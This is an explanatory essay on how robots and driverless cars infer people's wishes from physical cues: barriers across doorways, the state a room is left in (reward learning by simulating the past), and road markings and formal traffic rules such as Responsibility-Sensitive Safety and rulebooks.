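Land managers have also used easily passed barriers to keep hikers on trails. On an island in the Potomac, Hockett, Marion and Leung (2017), in *The efficacy of combined educational and site management actions*, tested signs at the trailhead, logs with "no hiking" symbols across unofficial paths, low fencing and a steward who talked to visitors. With all these measures in place, the share of hikers seen leaving the trail fell from 25.9 to 2.0 percent. In a survey, though, 43 percent of visitors admitted to leaving it on purpose, down from 70 percent. Both the educational message and the physical changes to the site helped, but these figures don't show what the logs would have achieved alone.

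### What robot planners count

To respond to the broom as most people do, a machine must detect that someone put it there on purpose, infer what that person wanted, and weigh that wish when deciding where to go. A planner that treats the broom only as an obstacle does none of this, and is the simplest decider in the model.

Research on such planners is called navigation among movable obstacles. Renault, Saraydaryan and Simonin reviewed this field in *Towards S-NAMO* (2019) and found that planners minimized distance, time, energy or the number of objects moved, and that none directly addressed social constraints. They proposed that robots also evaluate an object's "social movability", meaning whether people would accept a robot moving it.

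Some recent planners still leave this out. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-VLM*, describe a humanoid robot that decides whether to push an object aside or walk around it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, estimates the probability p that a push will work, and a second model corrects the estimate using about 20,000 simulated pushes. The planner then computes

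expected cost = cost to reach the object + p · (cost from there to the goal) + (1 − p) · (cost of falling back on another route)

and compares it with the cost of a detour. In an outdoor demonstration a chair blocked a shortcut while a longer way around was open. The robot cleared the chair and took the shortcut. This was what the researchers wanted, but the formula would give the same answer if a gardener had put the chair there to protect new grass.

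The four-legged robot in *MoMa-MO* (Song and Bai, 2026) has an arm for pushing obstacles and a large language model that chooses between pushing and going around. With a detour available, pushing cut the average task time from 66.3 to 45.2 seconds. The robot also keeps a record of each obstacle's type, position, size, apparent movability and past pushes. After failing to shift a heavily loaded box, it took the detour in all ten trials, whereas without the record of the failed push it proposed pushing again every time. The robot learned that the box wouldn't move, but its record had no place for whether someone had loaded the box to keep people out.

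This is a reasonable way to build a robot for a disaster site, where most of the debris wasn't put there to communicate anything. The language model in Song and Bai's robot may well be able to explain why people put chairs across corridors, but the planner uses it to judge whether objects can be moved and to compare routes, so that explanation is unlikely to affect the decision.

Other researchers do use what a model has learned about objects. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a vision-language model's scores for how strongly a robot should yield to different things, shown in the same spot and treated as the same size. A cardboard box scored 0.357, a person 0.513 and a hospital bed 0.553. Three people spread across the robot's path also scored higher than three in a tight group. This sensitivity to arrangement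 is promising, because a robot needs to treat a chair in a doorway differently from the same chair beside the doorway. But the hospital bed's high score reflects the kind of object it is rather than why someone put it there, which is what matters about a chair in a doorway.

A written request makes the inference much easier. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a legged robot that uses a vision-language model to label what is in view and to rate how risky and desirable each area is to walk on. When the researchers put up a roadwork sign with the words "Do not walk on path", the robot took a detour over the grass and returned to the path after a second sign. A robot whose planner used only the shape of the terrain walked into the construction site. On a hike around a Swiss lake, the robot with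 the vision-language model also kept out of private pastures that it could have crossed safely.

Miki and colleagues' robot had trouble with an actual barrier, however. On another hike, the model recognized a fence that closed off a construction zone, but the software that locates labeled objects in the image failed to mark it correctly. The information was lost before it could guide the robot's walking, so the robot walked into the fence and a person had to step in.

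Kumar, Guruprasad and Sandhan (2026), in *Multi-Task Visual Perception Network with LLM Conditioning for Autonomous Navigation*, deal with the last step, giving the restriction weight. Their planner scores a possible path τ (a path here, no longer a temperature) as

J(τ) = w_g · J_goal(τ) + w_o · J_obs(τ) + w_s · J_semantic(τ)

and picks the path with the lowest score. The first two terms penalize pointing away from the goal and coming close to physical obstacles. For the third, the software turns restricted zones, such as colored areas on the floor, into imaginary obstacles half a meter high. The weight w_s does some of the work of φ. The planner makes no attempt to infer what anyone wants, though, since its designers have already decided which kinds of area are off limits.

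### Telling a barrier from a lost umbrella

The model of Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger also assumes that the decider knows the original scene s₀ and so can see what the enforcer changed. A robot would have to infer the change, because someone who comes across a broom in a doorway usually doesn't know where it was before, only that brooms are more often somewhere else. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger suggest replacing the known scene with a probability distribution over earlier scenes, but they leave this for future work.

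Robots may have an advantage here. A hospital robot that uses the same corridor forty times a day can store a map from its last trip and detect that a chair has moved. On a first visit it has only general expectations, as a person would.

The model also assumes that someone moved the object deliberately, so knowing that it has moved is not enough. A soccer ball may have rolled in front of a door, and a wallet there has probably fallen out of a pocket. Someone left a delivery bag there on purpose, but not to keep people out. The model can't distinguish between these objects if they are equally easy to get past. An accidental arrangement, such as a worn path across a lawn, can still show what people want, but it isn't a request.

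People use several clues to tell whether an object was placed deliberately. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe research in which people, from infancy, associate order with the presence of an agent, although adults stop doing so when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order. An umbrella on the floor may have fallen, while one balanced across the arms of two chairs was almost certainly put there. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* reports that people are more likely to take a movement for a message if it is rare and repetitive. It seems plausible that people would take a row of five evenly spaced flowerpots for a message for the same reason, though those studies used movements and not objects.

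A small extension of the earlier example shows how doubt about intention affects the choice. Let q be the probability that someone placed the broom on purpose. If they did, the decider is 90 percent sure that they want people to use door A, and if they didn't, the broom is no evidence either way. The belief in favor of A is then 0.5 + 0.4q, and the decider turns back when

0.8 · φ · q > 1

With φ = 10, a 13 percent chance that the placement was deliberate is enough for the decider to turn back, while with φ = 1.5 the chance must be about 83 percent. A very cooperative robot that is poor at judging intentions will therefore keep turning back at stray soccer balls, and its operator may be tempted to lower φ when the problem is perception.

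### Knowing what a rope means and caring

The fifth premise of the argument for relying on places is that the machine is disposed to comply, which the model represents as φ. Nothing in the hallway can create this disposition. The broom, the doors and the effort of moving things may reveal what the enforcer wants, but the machine's designers must decide how much weight it should give to those wishes.

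A decider who fully understands the request conveyed by the broom but gives it no weight (φ = 0) takes the same door as one who sees only an obstacle, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching. Similarly, when a driverless car drives past a road closure, its path alone doesn't show whether it failed to detect the barrier, misunderstood it or gave it too little weight. Training on more pictures of closures might help with the first two problems but would do nothing for the third.

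The effect of φ also depends on the machine's other rewards. With the original numbers and φ = 10, the decider goes past the broom once door B is worth more than 9. An operator who raises the reward for fast delivery from 2 to 12 would get a robot that drives past brooms, even though nobody has changed φ or the robot's understanding of brooms. Designers who want to keep the disposition stable have to recheck it whenever they change the other rewards.

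They could avoid this by treating every easily passed barrier as a wall, much as Kumar and colleagues' planner treats restricted zones. But a request has exceptions that a wall doesn't. If someone has collapsed behind the rope, a robot carrying a defibrillator should go through. The formula allows this because getting through is then so valuable. A better reason is that whoever put up the rope would surely want the robot to pass. The belief ℓ has changed, and the robot would be acting on that person's wishes. A robot that passes because its own errand is important enough has a much weaker justification, and an operator should probably not let it make that judgment alone. Storing a request as a danger loses this distinction. Miki and colleagues' robot, for example, rated a wooden pallet as high-risk after they put a "do not step here" sign on it.

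A stanchion across a staircase may be meant only for visitors, like the sign on a staff door, so a robot also has to know its own role.

A chair left in a parking space is a harder case. In parts of Boston, people who have shoveled snow out of a space put a chair there to claim it. A driverless car could easily infer what they want, but not whether a few hours of shoveling gives them the authority to reserve part of a public street. A human driver who doubts the claim may still park elsewhere to avoid a quarrel. An empty car can spend a few minutes looking for another space, so giving way is a sensible default, but an ambulance crew that needs the space should move the chair.

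## Inferring what people want from the state in which they leave a place

People sometimes leave things for others to interpret, such as a broom laid across a doorway, but most of what they leave behind, such as shoes lined up by the front door, isn't meant to communicate anything. Shah and colleagues, who raised the problem of the forgotten vase, argue that a robot can still learn from it, because people have already arranged the places where they act partly as they want them. If Alice had wanted the vase in her living room broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. If this argument is right, the first premise, that places carry information about how to behave in them, can hold even where nobody meant to convey that information.

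### Working back from a room to a wish

The argument builds on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function and an agent learns by trial and error to maximize it. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. If Alice crosses a room by walking around the rug, a reward function that penalizes stepping on rugs makes her path more probable than one that ignores them. Usually more than one reward function fits the behavior. Alice may be protecting the rug, or she may like to walk past the window. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) lists several studies of this difficulty, which researchers call partial identifiability.

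A robot that arrives today has no record of Alice's behavior, only the room. The algorithm that Shah and colleagues propose, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), therefore considers everything she could have done before the robot came. It treats her reward in a state s as a weighted sum

R(s) = θ · f(s)

where f(s) lists features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and θ holds the weight she gives to each. It also assumes that she usually acts in line with these weights but chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good. For any θ, the algorithm can then work out how probable each possible past τ is, a past being a sequence of states and actions. It adds up the pasts that end in s₀, the state in which the robot finds the room:

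p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every past τ that ends in s₀

Starting from a guess, the algorithm adjusts θ until the observed state is as probable as possible, with some preference for small weights. The robot combines the result with the reward its designers stated:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here θ_spec might give one point for standing at the purple door and nothing for anything else. λ determines how much the stated task counts. If λ is too high, the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase, but if it is too low, the robot may never set off, because the inferred reward tends to favor leaving everything as Alice left it.

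The sum over pasts separates what Alice brought about from what would have happened anyway. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a vase that gathers dust under almost any reward function, so the dust reveals little about what Alice wants. Few reward functions would lead her to take the care needed to keep a vase intact in a busy room, so an intact vase reveals more. The robot can only make this distinction if it already knows that dust settles by itself and that broken vases don't mend themselves.

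People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people drawings of rooms with a small pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants judged which door someone had come in by and which of three corners that person was heading for. A model that summed over possible paths, much as RLSP does, predicted their judgments closely (r = 0.94). But the participants knew that the person had walked directly to one of the corners, whereas a robot in a stranger's house knows much less about what the residents might have been doing.

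### One vase, five visits

A small example shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that the owner of a vase cares about it. If the owner cares, the vase survives each visit to the room with probability 0.98, and if not, with probability 0.4. After one visit the vase is whole, so

P(cares | whole) = (0.5 · 0.98) / (0.5 · 0.98 + 0.5 · 0.4) ≈ 0.71

After five independent visits, the vase survives with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 if the owner cares and 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01 if not, so finding it whole raises the belief that the owner cares from 0.5 to 0.99. But if nobody ever walked near the vase, it would be whole in either case, and the belief would stay at 0.5.

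Repeated visits are strong evidence only if they are independent. If the owner always takes the same route to the same armchair, and that route misses the vase, the fifth visit adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A robot that counts visits but ignores routes will be much too confident about what the owner wants.

### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares in which an agent moves one step at a time. They compared it with three simpler methods. The first followed only the stated reward, and the second added a penalty for any change in the room's features. The third, relative reachability, penalized actions that made other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing, so it mostly avoided irreversible damage.

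| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples and a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, stated reward includes the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
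| Train needs a battery, stated reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, Alice had walked around the vase, and RLSP inferred that broken vases were bad. The second room added a toy train running on a track. The robot penalized for change broke the train immediately, because that stopped its position from changing. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, since no particular position helped explain what Alice had done.

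The apple test had no stated task. The basket had earlier been empty and now held two apples, so the robot using RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in it and kept picking them. None of the other methods did this. Shah and colleagues doubt that this behavior is always desirable, because a robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

In the battery tests, the train stopped after ten time steps unless someone put in a new battery. The robot started with the train running and one of the two batteries gone. Both penalty methods treated using up a battery as damage. RLSP kept the train running, but it also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting the train to run and wanting fewer batteries explain the state of the room almost equally well. This did no harm in the test, but in a real house, a robot that had learned the same thing might throw out a drawer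 full of spares.

The researchers designed these rooms to illustrate the idea. They gave the algorithm the features that mattered and a complete model of how each room worked, and they tuned λ. The tests therefore show that a single state can contain this information and that an algorithm can extract it under favorable conditions.

RLSP also requires a rough estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, her preferences remain uncertain. If it is too long, RLSP still infers that vases should be left alone, since they would have survived even longer, but it also infers that she cares little about apples, because someone who collected only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. The clinic's parcel shelf raises the same difficulty, because what a robot should infer from three parcels depends on whether couriers left them this morning or in March.

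### The vase that nobody walked past

In the last room, the vase stood far from any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal, but directly in the robot's path. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase. As in the example with the five visits, an intact vase that nobody has been near is hardly evidence of anything. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) reused these rooms in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* and consider it correct that an algorithm learns nothing about vases here.

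The robot's mistake is to act as if Alice were known to be indifferent when it has no evidence of what she wants. Suppose breaking a vase she cares about loses 20 points and a detour loses 1. If there is a 50 percent chance that she cares, walking over the vase has an expected loss of 10, and the detour is better whenever that chance is above 5 percent. RLSP doesn't make this calculation. It settles on a single best estimate of the reward weights, which stays near zero where it has no evidence. Shah and colleagues describe a version that keeps the whole range of plausible rewards and could support more cautious plans, but early trials were slow and noisy and they did not pursue it. Caution would also depend on an assumption that people more often want their vases whole than broken. The designers would have to supply that assumption, because the robot can't infer it from this room.

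RLSP did better with less information about where Alice had started. When the researchers replaced her known starting point with a uniform distribution over all possible ones, the algorithm avoided the distant vase. It now accounted for the possibility that she had started at the purple door, where the shortest path to her goal went straight over the vase. This is probably the more realistic version of the test, since a robot in a real building would seldom know where people had started.

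### From rooms to moving bodies

RLSP computes its sum exactly, which is only possible when a computer can go through every state of a tiny world. Lindner and colleagues' version, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts instead. It trains one neural network to guess the action that led to a given state and another to guess the state before that action. By alternating between them, it can run a simulation backward. It then repeats four steps:

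1. Simulate backward from the observed state to a possible earlier one.
2. Simulate forward from there, choosing actions that suit the current guess about the person's reward.
3. Compare the features that turn up in the two simulations.
4. Raise the reward for features of the backward run and lower it for those of the forward run.

If the current guess is that the person wants the vase broken, the forward run breaks it, while the backward run leaves it whole because it has to end in the observed room. The update then raises the value that the guess assigns to whole vases. Deep RLSP also learns its own features by training one network to encode each state as 30 numbers and another to reconstruct the state from them.

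Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". They trained the cheetah to run in the ordinary way, took a single snapshot of it in motion, and had Deep RLSP try to recover the behavior from that snapshot. The resulting cheetah scored 4,591 points for running forward, against 13,236 for the original. A much cruder method, which rewarded states that resembled the snapshot, scored 6,466 and was far better at running backward. Simulating the past was essential for a harder skill, balancing on the front leg. Deep RLSP learned this fairly well from one snapshot, though it sometimes fell over, and the crude method produced nothing similar. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) contrasts this one snapshot with the 750 human judgments that an earlier method needed to teach the cheetah to run. The tasks differ, so the contrast shows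 only roughly how much less human input Deep RLSP needs.

A snapshot of a cheetah is also an unusually informative trace, because it includes the speed of every joint and catches a trained performer in mid-action. A living room contains no speeds, and its owner may have done little that day to change it. When Lindner and colleagues returned to the gridworlds, Deep RLSP matched the original algorithm, but they had to specify the features by hand again, because nothing about a door in a gridworld distinguishes it from any other square. Their work left open whether a robot can learn by itself which features of a real room matter. Because errors accumulated over longer simulations, the backward simulations covered at most ten steps, which may be enough for a leap but is much shorter than the years over which people arrange a house.

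### The state of a room as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the state of a place as one of many kinds of evidence about what people want, alongside demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. In each case they ask what else the person could have done. The probability of an option c is

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where r is the person's reward function, ψ translates the option into the behavior it stands for, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on. With a room, the alternatives are all the other states in which people could have left it. If a carpet on the shortest route is still pristine, people must have chosen to walk around it, and a robot can infer that it should do so too.

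The formula differs slightly from RLSP, which adds up the probabilities of the pasts that lead to each state of the room. The formula instead averages the rewards of those pasts and then compares the states with one another. The main advantage of a common form is that a robot can combine evidence. If the pristine carpet leaves the robot unsure and Alice then switches it off as it rolls toward the carpet, it can multiply the two likelihoods. But Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the set of alternatives, and that a robot that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

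### Putting the groceries away

Recent work on tidying robots deals with a related problem in more realistic homes, without simulating the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in virtual settings such as a pantry, fridge or bathroom cabinet. Programs then had to place further objects where that person would have put them. The best program used both the person's earlier arrangements and the objects already in place, and it chose the same shelf as the person 59 percent of the time. A program that had only the current scene did so 37 percent of the time, or 31 percent in a kind of environment it hadn't been trained on.

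Only part of the difference is due to the missing history, because the better program also used GPT-4, by now an old language model, while the weaker one used no language model. The scores also understate how acceptable the results were, since one participant kept the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, and people who rated the programs' arrangements tolerated most variations. Still, the current state of a pantry seems to be weaker evidence than the gridworlds might suggest. A single stray object, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could mislead even the best program.

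In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) raised the score on the same test only slightly, to 61 percent. They also built a harder test in which some objects should stay where they are. A program based on a language model recognized 22 percent of these objects, while a small model trained on the individual user's habits recognized 56 percent. Of the tidying results, this is the closest to the case of the vase, where the robot mainly has to know what to leave alone. However, the users and their homes were synthetic, and a language model generated the arrangements.

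### Messes that nobody wanted

People put up with many things they dislike. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An arrangement can also reflect what was easy. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons why people put things where they do, including spatial practicality and habitual convenience. One of Collin and Ayub's synthetic users keeps everything on low and middle shelves because the high ones are out of reach. A robot that mistook this for a preference for low shelves might keep putting the cups near the floor after the user moved to a home with adjustable cabinets.

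In principle, a robot can account for how hard it would have been for someone to change what they left alone. Suppose a hallway lamp has been broken for a month, and the robot again starts with even odds that the owner cares. If the owner doesn't care, the lamp is still broken with probability 0.95. A robot that assumes repairs are easy might give a probability of only 0.1 that an owner who cared would have left the lamp broken, and its estimate that the owner cares would fall to about 0.10. If the robot has been told that the repair takes an electrician the owner can't afford, it might use 0.8 instead of 0.1, and the estimate would fall only to 0.46. The method can therefore handle neglect, but only if the robot has information about how hard the change would have been for this particular person, and a photograph of the hallway doesn't show whether the owner could afford the repair.

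Mistakes of this kind are usually mild, which partly answers the objection. A robot that wrongly preserves Bob's mess leaves him no worse off than before, whereas one that wrongly ignores a vase breaks it. Bob can also tell the robot to clean. The stated reward then favors a tidy room, while the inferred reward favors the mess. Shah and Krasheninnikov say that the robot should ideally notice this conflict and ask, but RLSP simply adds the two rewards.

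Leaving things as they are can also do harm. If the clinic's staff have stacked boxes in front of the fire exit for months, a robot that learns from the state of the corridor could put them back after an inspector has moved them. A robot can also arrive at an unrepresentative moment, such as during repainting, when the furniture is under sheets in the center of the room. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that sees only part of a long plan may infer bad rewards. They also point out that people want some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air, and RLSP would miss these.

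### Who got to shape the place

RLSP assumes that one person, Alice, shaped the environment, but many people shape a clinic or a street, and some have much more influence than others. Lindner and colleagues note that each person acts under constraints that others impose, and they expect this to require new algorithms. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest modeling people as having different tasks but the same wishes about what to leave alone. This might work well for vases, since hardly anyone wants them broken.

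This inference works less well for stairs. A robot that sees hollows worn into the broad stone steps at the front of an old library might conclude that people like to come in that way. But a wheelchair user who turned back at the bottom left no mark. She had no say in the design, and the steps would be there whatever she wanted, so they should not change the robot's belief about her wishes. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the steps are a choice only for someone who could have built something else. A robot that attributes the whole building to "people" will count her as content with it.

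The best-known example of such exclusion is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official behind the parkways, had made the bridges too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on public transit away from Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. The sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged it in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), pointing out that buses and trucks were banned from the parkways anyway and that other roads led to the beach. The urban historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on comparable parkways. This gives the story some support but doesn't settle what Moses intended.

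If historians with archives and witnesses cannot agree on why a bridge is low, a robot has little chance of inferring the reason from the clearance. The reason made no difference to bus passengers, who could pass only if the bus fit underneath. A robot that treats existing places as evidence of what people want can therefore perpetuate an old exclusion even if nobody, past or present, intended it.

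Even people who shape a place may have had little choice about what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who do not take existing preferences at face value, because unequal power affects what people come to want in matters such as work and care. If one member of a household always clears up after the others, a robot could infer from the spotless kitchen that she enjoys doing it, and leave the dishes for her. A longer record of the kitchen or a better model of its physics would not correct this, so someone would have to ask her, preferably when the others are out.

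A delivery robot looking for a place to wait at the library might choose the side ramp because few people use it. The robot's operator can prevent this with an explicit rule to keep ramps clear, even if they show little wear.

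## Road signs and lane markings and the rules they depend on

Road authorities publish guides to what their signs and markings mean. A machine needs these guides to interpret the road, but with them it should find streets easier to interpret than living rooms, where no guide explains an intact vase or a broom in a doorway. The American guide is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) now publishes as *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). Many other countries follow the United Nations' *Convention on road signs and signals* (1968), concluded in Vienna to make international traffic easier and roads safer. FHWA also bars road authorities from using a standard marking for anything except its prescribed meaning, which makes markings more reliable cues than household objects.

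### One junction

Suppose a car approaches a traffic light on an ordinary American street. Near the junction, its side of the street has two lanes, and a separate right-turn lane branches off. The table shows what the markings look like and what a driver must already know.

| What a camera can detect | What the driver must know |
|---|---|
| Two solid yellow lines along the middle | Yellow separates opposite directions, and two solid lines prohibit crossing to pass from either side |
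| One solid white line between two lanes | White separates traffic going the same way, and a single solid line discourages changing lanes without prohibiting it |
| A solid white line across the lane | Cars stop behind it when the light is red |
| A row of white triangles at the end of the turning lane, pointing at the car | Cars yield here to traffic on the street they are joining |

FHWA's current manual gives the meanings of the colors. The Missouri transportation department's version, *620.2 Pavement and Curb Markings (MUTCD Chapter 3B)*, covers center lines. The Maryland MVA's driver manual explains the white lane line. FHWA's *Chapter 3B. Pavement and Curb Markings*, from an older edition, describes stop lines and triangles.

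A solid line therefore has no single meaning. FHWA says it "discourages or prohibits crossing", depending on where it is. In Maryland, drivers may not change lanes across a double solid white line. Where the center of a road has one solid and one broken yellow line, drivers next to the broken line may cross to pass, but oncoming drivers, who are next to the solid line, may not.

Some traffic rules are not shown on the road. Florida law lets drivers cross a double yellow line to turn into a driveway, but the markings don't show this exception. British center lines are white, so a car programmed only with American rules might mistake the oncoming lane for a second lane in its own direction. At a Swedish junction without signs or markings, drivers yield to traffic from the right. A machine can apply that rule only if it knows it and is sure that it hasn't missed a sign.

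Trafiko's *Traffic Lights & Signals by Police Officer*, from a Swedish driver-education site, puts a police officer's directions first in the order of precedence, followed by traffic lights, signs and general rules. A driver waved on by an officer should therefore go even when the light is red. ikorkort.nu, another Swedish site, adds that customs officials, escorts for wide loads and road workers with a red flag can also direct traffic. A machine has to recognize who has this authority as well as what their gestures mean.

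Lane markings mainly show where traffic rules apply. The law states once, for every road, that drivers may not cross a double line to pass, and the paint marks the stretches where that rule applies. Tomic and colleagues used the same division for their museum robots, separating general norms from the grounding of those norms in one building. Designers can install a country's traffic code before a car leaves the factory and rely on cameras to detect where its rules apply, provided they can turn the code into something a program can check.

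### A safe gap, in logic and in meters

Engineers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gφ means that φ is always true during a given period, and Fφ means that φ is true at some point in it. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) observes that people must be able to apply traffic rules reliably, so the rules depend more on layout than on exact quantities such as how two cars' speeds compare. A program can express "the car on the right goes first" without measuring much.

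Following distance is harder. German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the car in front that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly. A simple version in temporal logic is

G((same lane ∧ other car in front) → gap ≥ d)

or, in words, whenever another car is ahead in the same lane, the gap is at least d. Fuller versions suspend the duty for a few seconds after another car cuts in, since the driver behind did nothing to shorten the gap.

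The logic leaves d open. A widely used way to calculate it comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up for a moment before its driver or software responds, and then brakes more gently:

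d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. b_min is the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking, and b_max is the maximum braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, d is zero.

If both cars travel at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 meters per second squared, the rear car covers 10.25 meters before it starts to brake and another 55.1 meters while braking. The front car covers 25 meters before it stops. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 40 meters, or two seconds of travel at its initial speed.

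When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. They prove by induction that a car doing this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof works because each dangerous period begins just as the gap stops being safe, and d is defined so that the proper response is enough from that point. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the road with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

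The proof holds for any values of the four assumptions, but the gap varies a great deal with them.

| Assumption changed, at 20 meters per second | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds | 73 m |
| Rear car guarantees braking of 6 instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 instead of 8 | 32 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m |

If a car leaves 65 meters behind the vehicle ahead, other drivers will move into the gap, but 32 meters will be too short if the driver ahead does brake at 8 m/s².

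### What counts as reasonable

RSS is meant to formalize the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "careful" depends on changing social norms, which courts clarify case by case. Their model replaces the word with limits on what a driver has to expect, such as b_max, and they argue that regulators should set the values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says the approach breaks safety down into conditions that a program can check. This is useful because anyone can then inspect and dispute the assumptions. But somebody still has to judge how hard a driver may reasonably expect others to brake, because mathematics can't determine it.

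Five common-sense rules underlie the model:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right-of-way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where the view is limited.
- Avoid an accident if this is possible without causing another.

"Recklessly" and "careful" need the same treatment as "reasonable". A car that changes lanes only when nobody behind would have to slow down is certainly careful, but in dense traffic it might never change lanes. A car that assumes every spot it can't see hides a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed would crawl past each parked truck. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

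The third rule shows how reading a signal literally can go wrong. Suppose a car is stuck in a junction when its light turns red. Drivers on the cross street have a green light, but they should still brake if they have room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a green light as giving drivers priority over other routes, but not permission to hit anything in their path.

Some of the model's assumptions about pedestrians depend on the location. On a residential street, a person standing in the road might walk in any direction, so cars have to allow for that. At a crossing where pedestrians have a red light, a car may assume that someone on the sidewalk will stay there, and may pass at normal speed. People usually drive this way, but if the pedestrian is a six-year-old whose ball has just rolled into the street, a careful driver slows down whatever the light shows. Designers could add rules for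 children and for balls, but the list of such rules has no obvious end.

### Passing a stopped van

A driverless car that never crosses a solid center line would be stuck behind a delivery van stopped in its lane until the van left. Traffic rules in Florida and Britain make exceptions for such cases. Florida's ban on crossing in no-passing zones does not apply when an obstruction makes crossing necessary. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white center line to pass a stationary vehicle if they need to and the road is clear.

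The exceptions contain words that someone has to interpret, such as "stationary". A van in a line of cars at a red light is stationary too, and pulling out to pass it would be wrong. People look for open rear doors, an empty driver's seat, flashing hazard lights or a clear road beyond the van. None of these is conclusive. Hazard lights may mean the driver is unloading for twenty minutes or has just stopped for an ambulance.

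Even with the exceptions written down, the car's rules can conflict, so designers need a way to decide which takes priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. The score for a 45-kilometer-per-hour limit might be the time spent above it, so a car that has to break the limit still keeps the violation short. A rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

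Censi and colleagues apply this to a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The car has four paths.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| D: cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

Censi and colleagues rank avoiding blockage highest and a short path lowest. This makes path A the worst, and C better than D because it is shorter. B and C cannot be compared until someone ranks lane keeping against clearance. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the line if clearance does. When the researchers tested both rankings in nuTonomy's planner with a stationary vehicle ahead, the planned paths differed in this way.

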